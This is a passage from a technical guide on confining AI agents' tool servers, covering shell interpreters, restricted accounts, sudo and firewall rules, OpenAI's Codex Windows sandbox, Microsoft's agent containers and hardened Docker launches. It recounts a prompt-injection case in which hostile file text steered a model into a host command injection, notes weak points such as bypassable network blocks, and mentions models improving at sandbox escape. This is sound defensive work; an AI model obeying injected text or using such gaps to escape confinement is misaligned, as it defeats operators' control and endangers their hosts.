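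The server also lets an operator define scripts that the model can start by name but not alter, much as the monitoring program NRPE has long done for remote checks. A fixed command can still behave differently if the model can change the files it runs. For example, one of the sample scripts in *MCP Shell* runs a Go project's tests. If the operator also turns on the tools for writing files, which are off by default, the model can write a test containing any code and then use the script to run it.

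### What fixed operations cost

Fixed operations also restrict legitimate work. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had only a catalogue of fixed tools, using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of simulated office tasks. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, the shell agents' average scores were 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher. With Opus 4.8, the share of these tasks solved completely was 50.6% with the shell and 24.1% with the fixed tools. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, the shell's advantage was 4.8 to 7.4 points. The shell agents also used 19–72% fewer tokens.

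The shell probably helps mainly because a model can combine many steps in one command and handle cases that nobody wrote a tool for. Mak and colleagues also tried letting the model write small programs that could call only the fixed tools. This reduced token use but improved the score in only one of the four combinations of model and task set. The shell still did better in all four.

The size of the gap depends partly on the tool catalogue. TheAgentCompany has no fixed tools, so the researchers wrote 60 for its 174 tasks, and the gap was larger there than on APEX-Agents, which came with its own tools. Both models tested are also older than the current ones. Still, agents did better with the shell in every comparison, so they will probably do noticeably worse on open-ended work with only fixed tools. The disadvantage is much smaller for a tool server with a narrow job, since an agent that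 only needs to read recent commits gains little from being able to run any command.

Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one. Their results don't support giving an agent an unconfined shell on an important machine.

### Interpreting commands without starting programs

Another design accepts shell commands but starts no programs on the host. The developer writes an interpreter that parses shell syntax and includes its own versions of common commands. When the model issues a `grep` command, the interpreter calls a function in its own process instead of running the host's `grep`.

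Datadog, a monitoring company, built such an interpreter, rshell, so that agents could investigate problems on customers' machines. According to Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, the agent sends a request to Datadog's servers, which forward it to the Private Action Runner, a program that the customer has installed on the host. rshell, which is part of that program, parses the command, carries it out with functions written in Go and sends back the output.

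This closes both gaps described earlier. The same interpreter that applies the rules also expands variables and runs embedded commands, so no other program can interpret the line differently. rshell can therefore offer pipes, loops and command substitution, the feature that defeated cli-mcp-server. The commands also can't start programs on the host. `find` and `xargs` can run only the commands that rshell permits. rshell's `awk` has no working way to call the system, and its `sort` cannot write to a file.

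According to Datadog's *rshell* (2026), the documentation for version 0.0.22, access is blocked by default, so a program that embeds the interpreter must list the commands and directories it allows. The environment is also empty. The default mode allows writing only to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives. A remediation mode allows writing in directories that the embedding program marks as writable, so a customer who wants a read-only tool should check which mode is in use.

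The directory list also has exceptions. The commands `ss`, `ip route` and `df` report network connections, routes and disk space by reading fixed system locations, regardless of the list. The model can't redirect them to other files, but an operator who considers this information sensitive has to disable the commands. For symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, Datadog states that reads follow a link out of its allowed directory but also that nothing outside the list can be opened. This probably means a link can lead from one allowed directory to another, which is worth testing before relying on it. Datadog also describes rshell as having no outgoing network access, although its `ping` command sends packets to another machine.

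Datadog manages the list of permitted commands from its own servers and can switch off a single command immediately if someone finds a flaw in it. This is faster than waiting for every customer to install an update, but it means Datadog controls much of the policy. Customers can reduce their dependence on Datadog's choices by setting narrower lists of commands and directories in the local configuration.

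Strands Shell, from the open-source project Strands Agents, uses the same basic design for a wider range of work. Strands Agents describes it as a shell developers can embed in Python or Node.js programs or run as an MCP server. It has its own versions of dozens of commands and shows the agent only the directories the developer has connected. Unlike rshell, it is meant for agents that edit code and call web services, so it supports writing files and includes `curl`, which sends web requests.

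The developer can connect a directory in copy mode, where the agent works on a copy in memory, or in direct mode, where its changes reach the real files. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* warns that the configuration file defaults to copy mode but the Python and Node.js interfaces default to direct mode. A developer who moves a working configuration into code without specifying the mode could therefore let the agent change the real files.

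Web access requires a list of permitted addresses, and by default the shell blocks private networks and the cloud metadata service. If a web service needs a key, the shell adds it to requests sent to that service's address, so the agent can use the key without seeing it.

Both designs still depend on the correctness of the interpreter, because the kernel limits whole processes, not the functions inside them. If the Private Action Runner's account can read a private key outside rshell's allowed directories, only the path-checking code keeps the key from the agent, and a bug in that code would expose it. The server could instead start a real `grep` under an account with no access to the key, and a bug in `grep` would not change that account's permissions.

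Go prevents most of the memory errors that let attackers take over C programs, but it can't prevent logic mistakes in a path check. Rewriting dozens of commands also creates a lot of new code that has been used far less than the standard tools.

Strands Agents calls its shell "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox". Its security guarantees exclude attacks that exploit memory errors in the interpreter and deliberate attempts to exhaust the processor or memory. Strands Agents considers the shell sufficient on its own for a coding agent working on a repository. For hostile code from an untrusted user, it recommends running each shell inside a container or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

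The recommendation for coding agents is somewhat lenient, given the risk of prompt injection. An interpreter greatly reduces what a hijacked agent can do, but the process running it should also have few privileges.

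## Running commands under a restricted user account

The kernel grants or denies most requests based on user ID, so the simplest way to limit a tool's rights is to run it as a different user. A restricted account is an operating-system user with few rights that an administrator creates for a tool. Web servers and databases have run this way for decades. An attacker who takes over such a server gets its account's files, not the administrator's.

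The profile for `commit_history` already names such an account, `history`, which only has to read one repository.

### Setting up the account on Linux

The administrator runs four commands as root to create the restricted account and let it read the repository. Root is the Unix account that the kernel exempts from most access checks.

```
useradd --system --user-group --no-create-home --shell /usr/sbin/nologin history
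chgrp -R history /srv/repos/shop
chmod -R g=rX,o= /srv/repos/shop
find /srv/repos/shop -type d -exec chmod g+s {} +
```

The first command creates a service account with the login shell `nologin`, which rejects login attempts. The account belongs only to a group of the same name, because each additional group would give it more rights.

The other commands share the repository. The developer still owns its files, but they now belong to the group `history`, which can read but not write them. Everyone else loses access. The last command makes new files inherit the group, so the tool can also read future commits, provided the developer's default permissions let groups read new files. The tool's account should not own the repository, because an owner can always restore write permission. For the same reason, root should own the tool server's program files. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks the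 server once can rewrite its code and keep control after a restart.

The server then has to start as `history`, but a client that launches it over stdio passes on the developer's identity. One solution uses systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions. It listens on a Unix socket, a special file through which local programs exchange data, and starts a server under the right account whenever a client connects. This file describes the service:

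```
# /etc/systemd/system/history-mcp@.service
[Service]
# The restricted account and its only group
User=history
Group=history
# A program that root owns and history cannot change
ExecStart=/opt/history-mcp/server
# Take requests from the socket and send replies to it
StandardInput=socket
StandardOutput=socket
StandardError=journal
# Never gain rights by running another program
NoNewPrivileges=yes
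# Hold no part of root's authority
CapabilityBoundingSet=
# Limits for the server and everything it starts
MemoryMax=512M
TasksMax=16
```

A second file describes the socket and makes the developer's account, here called `dev`, the only ordinary user who can connect:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/history-mcp.socket
[Socket]
ListenStream=/run/history-mcp.sock
SocketUser=dev
SocketMode=0600
Accept=yes

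[Install]
WantedBy=sockets.target
```

In the client's configuration, a small relay program such as `socat` replaces the original command and connects its input and output to the socket. The relay runs under the developer's account but only passes text along.

Because systemd now starts the server, the server doesn't inherit environment variables, open files, groups or a working directory from the developer's session. However, all tools on this server share its account, so a tool with a different profile needs its own server and account.

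A bug in a setuid program owned by root, such as `sudo`, could give the `history` account root privileges. `NoNewPrivileges` prevents this by making the kernel ignore the setuid bit when the server or any of its descendants runs a program, and none of them can turn the setting off. It doesn't remove privileges a process already has, so it does little for a server that runs as root from the start. It also doesn't stop a process from requesting actions from a privileged service that is already running.

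### When an operation needs one elevated right

Suppose another tool, `restart_web`, has to restart a website's service, which normally only root can do. Running its whole server as root would give a hijacked tool the entire host. The usual alternative is `sudo`, which runs a command as another user if a rules file allows it. If the tool runs as an account called `webtool`, the rule could be:

```
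webtool ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart shop-web.service
```

When a rule contains arguments, `sudo` accepts only those arguments, so `webtool` can restart this service and no other. An asterisk in the rule removes most of that protection, because it matches any text, including spaces and further options.

OSAPI's *Agent Hardening* shows how wildcards in `sudo` rules can give a restricted account root access. OSAPI is software for managing Linux machines remotely. Its "agent" is an ordinary background program, not a language model, but it has the same problem as a tool server. In its least-privilege mode, which is off by default, it runs read-only commands under its own account and uses `sudo` for commands that change something. Of the 24 rules in the guide, 19 end in an asterisk. One allows any shell command that starts with `echo`, which OSAPI needs for setting passwords,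 so the account can run any command as root by putting it after `echo` and a semicolon. Another lets the account change the owner of any file. Separating reads from writes still prevents accidents, but it would barely slow down an attacker who controls the account.

At startup, OSAPI runs each command through `sudo` with `--version` and exits if any of these checks fails. A `sudo` rule that allows only one exact command blocks this check, so tightening the rules may prevent OSAPI from starting.

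Linux also divides root's authority into about 40 parts called capabilities, which are unrelated to the tokens that Hardy proposed. A tool that sends raw network packets can run with only `CAP_NET_RAW`. But some capabilities are almost as powerful as root. OSAPI's service file grants six, including `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which allows writing to any file regardless of its owner, even the file with the `sudo` rules. Because of how the service file grants them, every command that OSAPI starts receives all six. OSAPI notes that the arbitrary commands it runs for users inherit whatever privileges the program has.

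No capability fits `restart_web`, because restart requests go to systemd, not the kernel. Instead, the administrator can set up a small root-owned helper by defining another socket that only `webtool` can open and a service that runs the `systemctl` command above as root on each connection. The helper ignores anything the tool sends, so an attacker can't manipulate it through input. If a helper does need input, such as a service name, it should check the name against a fixed list, because it could become another confused deputy. A hijacked tool can still restart the website repeatedly, so the helper should also limit how often it acts.

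Unlike `sudo`, the socket helper also works under `NoNewPrivileges`, because systemd starts the root process and the tool only connects to it. `sudo` depends on the setuid bit, which has no effect under that setting. OSAPI therefore sets `NoNewPrivileges=no` in its service file, which leaves every other setuid program on the host available as well. `sudo` may still fail, because the file limits the service to six capabilities and leaves out the two that `sudo` normally uses to change user and group. An installation that relies only on capabilities granted by systemd could turn `NoNewPrivileges` back on, but doing so would disable capabilities attached to the program file, which OSAPI offers as another option.

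Checkmk, which makes monitoring software, had to move a program that ran as root to an ordinary account. An older option changed only the account that systemd used, so every part that needed root stopped working. The replacement, described in Checkmk's *Linux agent* (2025), leaves root as the owner of the program's static files and gives the new account access through a group, as in the repository example. Commands that need root start with `sudo --non-interactive`, which fails immediately instead of waiting for a password.

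Checkmk supplies a template for the `sudo` rules instead of installing them, and asks administrators to check it against their own security requirements before copying it. Until they do, some monitoring data may be missing, which is safer than granting excess rights. Administrators must also arrange any rights that plug-ins need. Checkmk decided against setuid programs and capabilities because their consequences "can be underestimated too easily", and OSAPI's list of six supports that judgement. The design still leaves one route to root. If an administrator has turned on automatic updates, they run as root, so anyone who can tamper with an update can take over the host.

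For a new tool server, a helper behind a socket is usually the best choice, because the server never needs a way to become root. `sudo` makes more sense for existing software with many scattered commands, as long as each rule names the exact command.

### Firewall rules for one account

File permissions don't restrict network connections, but a firewall can do so for a single account. `commit_history` has no permitted network destinations, so on Linux an administrator can block everything that `history` tries to send:

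```
nft add table inet tools
nft add chain inet tools out '{ type filter hook output priority 0; }'
nft add rule inet tools out meta skuid history reject
```

The last line rejects packets from any socket that belongs to `history`, including packets sent to services on the same machine. It doesn't affect Unix sockets, so the client can still reach the server. The rules disappear at the next reboot unless the administrator saves them in the firewall's configuration.

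If the tool ran under the developer's account, a firewall rule blocking its network access would also cut off the developer's browser and email. The firewall can block the tool alone only if the tool has an identity separate from the developer's. OpenAI had to redesign a sandbox on Windows because it lacked this separate identity.

### How OpenAI confined Codex on Windows

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on developers' own computers. By default it can read almost any file, but it can write only in the project's directory and needs the user's permission to use the internet. On macOS and Linux, it enforces these limits with the process sandboxes those systems provide. The Windows version had no sandbox in September 2025, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read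 files, or let Codex run everything unchecked.

OpenAI considered three existing Windows mechanisms. AppContainer confines an application to resources it declares in advance. The operating system enforces this, but it suits programs with known needs, and Codex runs shells, compilers, package managers and whatever else a task requires. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine with a strong boundary, but Codex would work in a separate desktop instead of on the user's own files and tools. Windows Home also doesn't include the feature.

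The last candidate was Windows integrity levels, which rank processes and files by trustworthiness. A low-integrity process cannot write to a file with a higher level, even if the file's ordinary permissions allow it. Codex could have run at the low level after marking the project directory as low too. But integrity levels would then no longer have stopped other low-integrity processes on the machine from changing the developer's code.

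OpenAI then built its own sandbox, at first aiming never to ask for administrator rights. Windows identifies users, groups and login sessions by security identifiers, or SIDs, and each file has an access control list that states what each SID may do. A SID need not belong to a real user, so the setup program created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it write access to the project's directory and any others the user had configured. It denied the same SID write access to three subdirectories, including `.git`, which can contain scripts that Git runs automatically. A script planted there could later run with the developer's full rights.

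Codex started each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the record of identity and privileges that Windows attaches to a process, and this kind makes Windows check every write twice:

1. The user who owns the token must have permission to write.
2. At least one SID on a separate list in the token must also have permission. Codex listed `Everyone`, the current login session and `sandbox-write`.

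A command that tries to change a letter in the developer's documents folder passes the first check because the developer may edit the letter. It fails the second because the letter's access list includes the developer but none of the three listed SIDs. A change to a file in the project passes both checks. Reading requires only the first check, so the command can read whatever the developer can.

This version was weak at restricting network access. Installing a Windows Firewall rule requires administrator rights, so OpenAI used environment variables instead. Several set the proxy for web traffic to an address where nothing was listening. Another replaced the command that Git uses for SSH connections with one that fails immediately. Codex also put a directory of dummy SSH programs at the front of the search path, so they would run instead of the real ones.

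This stopped many ordinary tools, but only because they read the variables and followed the search path. An attacker's code could ignore both and open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and points out that harmless programs with their own networking code would bypass it too.

Even after OpenAI accepted the need for administrator rights, the firewall could not single out the right processes. It could not match the invented SID because it checks the token's owner, not the extra list. A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover the Python or Git processes that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs. A rule for the user would block the developer's own traffic too. Blocking particular ports or addresses was also unsuitable, because the aim was to stop all outgoing traffic from one group of processes.

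The current design therefore runs commands under accounts that Codex creates. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`, and a second account, `CodexSandboxOnline`, runs commands that may use the network. Commands under either account still have a write-restricted token with the same three kinds of SID, so the limits on writing remain. The setup program encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them, to keep a command in the offline account from getting the online account's password.

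`codex.exe` runs as the developer, and Windows would not reliably let it start a process with another user's restricted token, so starting a command now takes two steps. `codex.exe` first starts a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, as the sandbox user. That program then creates the restricted token from its own token and uses it to start the command.

Setting up this design requires an administrator's approval, which many company computers don't allow. OpenAI's user documentation, *Windows*, calls the two-account version `elevated` and the earlier version, kept as a fallback, `unelevated`. If setup fails, Codex may switch to the fallback, where the network block again depends on environment variables, so users who rely on that block should check which mode is active. Even when setup appears to succeed, commands can fail with error 1385, which means that company policy denies the new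 accounts the kind of login they need.

The other drawback is that the new accounts need broad read access. Windows users normally cannot read each other's profile directories, where most personal files and many developer tools are stored, so Codex would have failed at simple tasks under these accounts. The setup program therefore gives both accounts permission to read the real user's profile, along with the main Windows and program directories. This follows from OpenAI's goal that the sandbox should be able to read what the user can, but it goes well beyond least privilege. A hijacked command may be able to read personal documents unrelated to the project. It can send them out directly if it runs under the online account, but under the offline account they can leave only through the command's output, which goes back to the model.

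OpenAI's choice is understandable for an agent that has to work with any developer's tools. But the requirements of `commit_history` are known, and its account doesn't need this access.

### Microsoft's agent accounts and Execution Containers

Microsoft has been building separate accounts for agents into Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced standard accounts, without administrator rights, that start with limited permissions and get more only when the user grants them. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a Windows session with its own desktop. Windows can then record whether each action came from the agent or the user, which OpenAI's shared sandbox accounts were not primarily designed to do.

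An administrator has to turn the feature on, which enables it for every user of the computer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that an agent can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The first preview granted read and write access to all six. Later preview builds ask for consent and let the user choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. The choice still applies to all six folders together, so giving an agent access to an invoice in Downloads also gives it access to the photos in Pictures.

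Microsoft uses the same accounts for MCP servers that are installed as Windows packages and listed in the system's registry of servers. Such a server cannot read the user's files or credentials by default, but it can use the internet and run programs inside its session. According to Microsoft's documentation on containing MCP servers, the user grants file access to the host app, the application that connects to the servers, rather than to individual servers. If a document-search server gets permission to read files, a weather server used by the same app gets it too, and could read a document and send it out. Servers distributed as MCP bundles, a simpler package format, cannot run in this confined form.

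Execution Containers (MXC) is a more general system. Developers list the files and network destinations that code may use, and MXC turns the list into limits that Windows enforces. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced it on 2 June 2026 as an early preview with two kinds of isolation. Process isolation is meant for short commands that must start quickly. Session isolation runs an agent under its own account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, and suits long tasks. The initial version was to support only sessions without an interactive desktop.

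Microsoft warned on the project's page that some of the policies the MXC preview generated were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. Session isolation was still experimental, and on Windows MXC could not yet filter network traffic by host.

MXC has since moved from preview to general availability, according to Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. ilsoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* dates the release to 7 October 2026. Session isolation needs Windows 11 build 26100.9550 or later on version 24H2, or 26200.9550 or later on 25H2. Isolation in small virtual machines remains experimental. ilsoftware.it also describes the older agent workspaces as experimental and separate from MXC, so MXC is the better choice for a developer who wants a supported product.

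Only MXC's session containers use a separate account. Its process containers build on AppContainer, which OpenAI found too narrow for Codex, yet Codex was among the products that supported MXC at its release. MXC makes it easier to discover what a program needs. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a learning mode that blocks and records forbidden operations, and a permissive mode that records them but lets them through. A developer can use the record to draft a permission profile, though, as usual with such records, it omits permissions needed only by code that didn't run. These records are available only for process containers on Windows.

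Companies cannot yet manage all of this centrally. In October Microsoft promised that they would "soon" be able to apply its Agent 365 controls to agents on a user's own computer and use Entra, its identity service, to tell agents from users.

### What a separate account leaves open

A process running under a restricted account can still access anything that every user can. On a typical Linux machine, `history` can read most configuration files in `/etc` and see the command lines of other users' processes, which sometimes contain passwords. Windows agent accounts can likewise open any folder that all authenticated users can. Some folders may also be writable. Codex's write-restricted tokens have `Everyone` on their list, so a folder that `Everyone` may write to passes the second check. Codex warns about such folders, and OpenAI advises removing the permission where appropriate.

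A separate account can also reach services that trust any local process. The `nft` rule above blocks network connections to them, but not connections through a Unix socket that every user can open. If a service listening on such a socket has more rights than `history` and carries out requests from any local process, the attacker can use those rights.

Processes that share an account have little protection from each other. One can stop another and, unless the system restricts debugging, read its memory, including keys or data from a different call. Even with one account per tool, two simultaneous calls to the same tool can interfere with each other, so an account cannot enforce a separate profile for each call.

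Finally, all accounts on a host share the same kernel. Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2022, let an ordinary user become root by overwriting files they were only permitted to read. No choice of user, group or `sudo` rule would have prevented it. Models are also getting better at escaping sandboxes, which Microsoft gives as a reason for adding small virtual machines to MXC. A host that separates its tools only by account should get kernel updates quickly and is poorly suited to running untrusted code.

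## Running commands in a container

A fixed command doesn't confine a tool that runs code from the repository, as with mcp-shell's test script. Suppose a tool called `run_tests` runs the shop project's Python tests. Under a restricted account, a hostile test could still read much of `/etc`, list other users' processes and connect to local services. A container prevents most of this.

A container is a group of ordinary processes with its own view of files, network and users. It starts from an image, a package of files containing a program and the libraries it needs. Docker makes a container by combining several kernel features, because Linux has no single feature called a container.

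### Namespaces, control groups and capabilities

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one kind of system resource. In a separate mount namespace, a test can open the image's files and any directories the launcher adds, but not the developer's home directory or the Unix sockets of host services. A process namespace prevents the test from listing, stopping or debugging processes outside the container. A network namespace has its own interfaces, addresses and ports, so `localhost` means the container, not the host. A user namespace translates user IDs, so root inside the container can be an ordinary user outside it.

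User namespaces are off by default, according to Docker's security documentation. Root in a standard container therefore has the same user ID as root on the host, and only the container's other restrictions limit what it can do.

Control groups limit the memory, processor time and number of processes a container can use, to prevent one container from using up the machine's resources. They don't protect data, because a process that stays within its memory limit can still read every file in the container.

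Linux divides root's authority into capabilities, and root in a container can use only those the container is granted. Docker grants a short list by default, so root can't load kernel modules or mount file systems. The default list still lets root change the owner of files and ignore their permissions, which most tools don't need to do. Docker also applies a seccomp filter, which blocks some system calls.

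### A launch command, setting by setting

This command runs the tests with much tighter limits than Docker's defaults:

```
docker run --rm --pull never --log-driver none \
  --user 992:991 --env HOME=/tmp \
  --read-only \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/repos/shop,dst=/src,readonly \
  --workdir /src \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=256m \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
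  --network none \
  --pids-limit 128 \
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g --cpus 2 \
  registry.example.com/shop-tests@sha256:DIGEST \
  timeout --signal=KILL 300 python3 -m pytest
```

**Non-root user.** The tests run as user 992, an ID the administrator has reserved for this tool, and group 991, the `history` group that can read the repository. Without `--user`, they would run as root unless the image specified another user, and an attacker who escaped the container could have root access to the host. The kernel checks permissions by numeric ID, so the IDs must match those on the host. Programs often fail under a new user because the image lets only root write to their directories, or because they look up a user name that the image doesn't contain. Setting `HOME` to `/tmp` gives them somewhere to write caches and settings.

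**Read-only files.** Docker normally gives each container a writable layer on the host's disk, usually without a size limit, so a runaway log could fill it. `--read-only` makes that layer read-only, which also stops the tests from altering the image's programs, but software that writes logs or lock files next to its own code will fail. The `--mount` line makes the repository read-only too. This prevents a test from planting code there, but it also prevents a test suite from updating its stored expected results.

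**Temporary storage.** `--tmpfs` provides 256 MB of in-memory storage, which is deleted when the container stops. Files stored there count towards the container's memory limit. The `noexec` option prevents the kernel from running program files from this storage, although Python can still read and run a script there. It also breaks programs that unpack compiled libraries into `/tmp` before loading them.

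**Capabilities and new privileges.** `--cap-drop ALL` removes all capabilities, including the ones Docker grants by default, and `no-new-privileges` has the same effect as the systemd setting for `history`. For a process that already runs as an ordinary user, both mainly protect against setuid programs in the image and against someone later deleting `--user`. They often break images that start as root and switch to another user. Docker recommends adding back only the capabilities such an image needs.

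Running the container with `--network none` cuts it off from outside networks, so hostile test code can't send the repository to an outside server or fetch credentials from a cloud metadata service. Tests that start a server on `localhost` still work because the container has its own loopback interface. DNS lookups, connections to remote databases and package downloads fail.

The last of these is a serious restriction for tools that run whatever code the model writes. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li et al., 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, so the initial code didn't show every package the session would use. `run_tests` avoids this problem because the developer knows which packages the tests use and can put them in the image. For less predictable tools, Anthropic's guide to deploying agents describes a setup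 that keeps `--network none` and connects the container to a proxy on the host through a Unix socket.

**Process limit.** `--pids-limit` caps how many processes and threads a container can have at once. This stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the host can't start anything else. Parallel test runners may also hit the limit and fail with an error about unavailable resources. *AgentLens* (2026) found that the median number of programs started per tool call ranged from 3 to 117 across agent frameworks. Those are totals, not counts of simultaneous processes, but the range suggests that one default won't suit every tool.

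**Memory limit.** The two memory settings have the same value because Docker would otherwise let the container use another 2 GB of swap space on disk. When the container reaches the limit, the kernel kills a process in it, and exit code 137 is often the only explanation. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) points out that memory use is hard to predict for an agent that can run anything, because the model chooses each tool only at run time. If the agent runs only a fixed test suite, the developer can measure how much memory the suite uses.

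`DIGEST` stands for a checksum of the image's contents, which pins the command to that exact image. A tag such as `latest` can later point to a different image, so an attacker who took over the registry account could replace the tests' software. The checksum prevents this, but security fixes don't arrive until someone builds a new image and changes the command.

`--pull never` makes the call fail if the image isn't already on the host. Downloading an image during a call can take longer than the work itself. Sivaraman and colleagues found that an uncached image with three Python packages, including PyTorch, took 17.4 seconds to be ready to use. Downloading and unpacking the layer with those packages took 15.0 seconds of that.

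The `timeout` command runs inside the container because killing the `docker` command from outside can leave the container running. The `--log-driver none` option stops Docker from saving the tests' output to the host's disk, but the tool server still has to limit how much output it reads.

### The program that starts the container

The `docker` command sends requests through a Unix socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, to the Docker daemon, a background program that creates the containers and normally runs as root. Anyone who can use the socket can request a container with write access to the host's entire file system. On a typical Linux installation, members of the `docker` group can use the socket, so membership amounts to root access on the host.

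A tool that launches containers can therefore be more dangerous than the code inside them. Every limit in the command above applies to the tests, but the server that starts them can also start a container without any. Adding `history` to the `docker` group would undo the restrictions on that account, even with `NoNewPrivileges` enabled.

Some developers also mount the socket inside a container so that an agent can build images, but this gives the agent's code the same power over the host. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., 2026) found that excess permissions were a recurring reason that attackers who controlled an agent could escape its container.

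Docker warns that when a web server creates containers on request, a user may supply crafted parameters that change what Docker does. An MCP server called node-code-sandbox-mcp, which runs JavaScript in Docker containers, had a bug of this kind in 2025. According to GitHub's *GHSA-5W57-2CCQ-8W95* (2025), its tool for stopping containers appended the container ID from the model to `docker rm -f` and passed the result to a shell on the host.

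CVE-2025-53372 was an ordinary command injection flaw in the server that launches the container. A crafted ID could add a second command, which would run outside the container with the server's rights, so no container setting would have prevented it. Because the server has to control Docker, those rights would usually amount to root on a standard Linux installation.

The attacker didn't need direct access to the model either. GitHub describes how hostile text in a file could reach the model through the output of code running in the container and get it to call the stop tool with a crafted ID. If the user had turned on automatic approval, the call would have run without confirmation.

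GitLab's *CVE-2025-53372* (2025) rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected. GitHub's advisory recommends passing the arguments as a list, as `commit_history` does. This removes the shell, but Docker could still interpret an ID that starts with a hyphen as an option. A safer server would choose the container names itself and accept stop requests only for names on its own list.

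### Rootless engines and separate launchers

A rootless engine runs containers without root privileges on the host. It uses a user namespace that maps root inside the container to the engine's own account outside it. Docker offers this as an option, and Podman, a largely compatible alternative, works this way whenever an ordinary user runs it. With a rootless engine, an attacker who takes over the launcher gets the rights of the engine's account rather than root's, so the engine should run under a dedicated account, not the developer's.

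There is some direct evidence that this helps. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes how an engineer who deploys rootless Podman on the build machines of GNOME, a Linux desktop project, ran an exploit for Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that had just become public. The kernel rejected the exploit's attempt to gain root on the host. The test covered only one exploit and one configuration, so it doesn't show that rootless containers would protect against every kernel flaw.

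Rootless engines take more work to set up. According to *Sandlock*, rootless Docker needs kernel support for user namespaces and a range of extra user IDs in `/etc/subuid`. Assigning those IDs normally relies on setuid helper programs, so the service that starts the engine can't use `NoNewPrivileges`, although the containers still can. The engine also maps the IDs given to `--user` to different IDs on the host, so a container started with the launch command above may be unable to read the repository. Administrators should also check the resource limits, because rootless Docker ignores them unless systemd manages a current version of control groups.

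User namespaces also pose a security risk because they let ordinary users reach kernel code otherwise available only to root. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that let a user inside a container become root on the host. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, noted that an attacker must be able to create network namespaces to exploit the flaw, which Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 allows ordinary users to do by default. An administrator could block this by disabling user namespaces for ordinary users, but rootless engines would then stop working.

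The other approach is to keep the Docker socket away from the tool server. A small separate program, the launcher, has access to the socket and accepts only fixed requests, like the helper that restarts the website for `restart_web`. To run the tests, the server sends only the name `run_tests`, and the launcher supplies the whole command. An attacker who controls the server therefore can't mount another directory or remove a limit. The launcher still has to check any value in a request, such as the name of a test file.

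Nvidia's OpenShell, a runtime for confining whole agents, also separates these roles. According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), the user creates an agent and sets its policy through a gateway, and a component called the compute driver deploys the sandbox. The sandbox's only network path leads to a supervisor that checks the agent's requests, so the agent has no direct connection to the component that creates containers.

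A rootless engine is easier to add to an existing MCP server that calls `docker`, because the server's code can often stay the same. For a new tool, it is worth using both the launcher and a rootless engine. The launcher's fixed requests limit what a hijacked server can do, and if the launcher has a bug, the rootless engine keeps the attacker from gaining root through Docker.

### When a shared kernel is too weak

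All these measures depend on the host's kernel, which the containers share. According to Docker's documentation, the namespace code has been in wide use since 2008, which is a reasonable sign that it is mature. But code in a container can also reach much of the rest of the kernel, where a series of serious flaws has come to light in 2026.

Copy Fail became public on 29 April, and another flaw, Dirty Frag, followed a week later, according to InfoQ (2026). Docker's default profiles began blocking the kernel feature that Copy Fail exploited only in version 29.4.3 of its engine. On 27 May, Docker (2026) reported that Ubuntu still had no kernel patch, so Ubuntu users had to upgrade the engine instead. Red Hat published the IPv6 flaw on 1 July and had released fixes for all its affected products by 14 July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the IPv6 flaw to its list of flaws that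 attackers are known to exploit.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That count overstates the danger, because kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security, and most of these bugs don't let code escape a container. One that Cybernews describes requires a network administration capability, which the launch command above removes. The delay between a disclosure and an installed patch is a better measure of the danger, and it can last weeks, as the Ubuntu case shows.

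For `commit_history`, a hardened container on a promptly updated host is probably enough, since an attacker would first need a bug in Git to run code. `run_tests` is riskier because anyone who can edit a test can run a kernel exploit directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends stronger isolation than a standard container for any agent that executes generated code. The same applies to a host that serves several customers or holds production keys.

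gVisor, originally from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. When a test opens a file, a process called the Sentry handles the request in its own code and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry before reaching much of the real kernel. gVisor needs no special hardware, and once an administrator has installed it, adding `--runtime=runsc` to the Docker command is enough to use it. However, it reimplements Linux's behaviour, so programs that depend on unusual features may not work.

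A microVM, which is a small virtual machine, instead runs its own complete Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate that kernel from the host. A flaw in the kernel gives an attacker control of the microVM but not of the host. To control the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, or in the software that emulates their disks and network cards. Amazon's Firecracker leaves out most emulated devices to reduce the code an attacker can reach.

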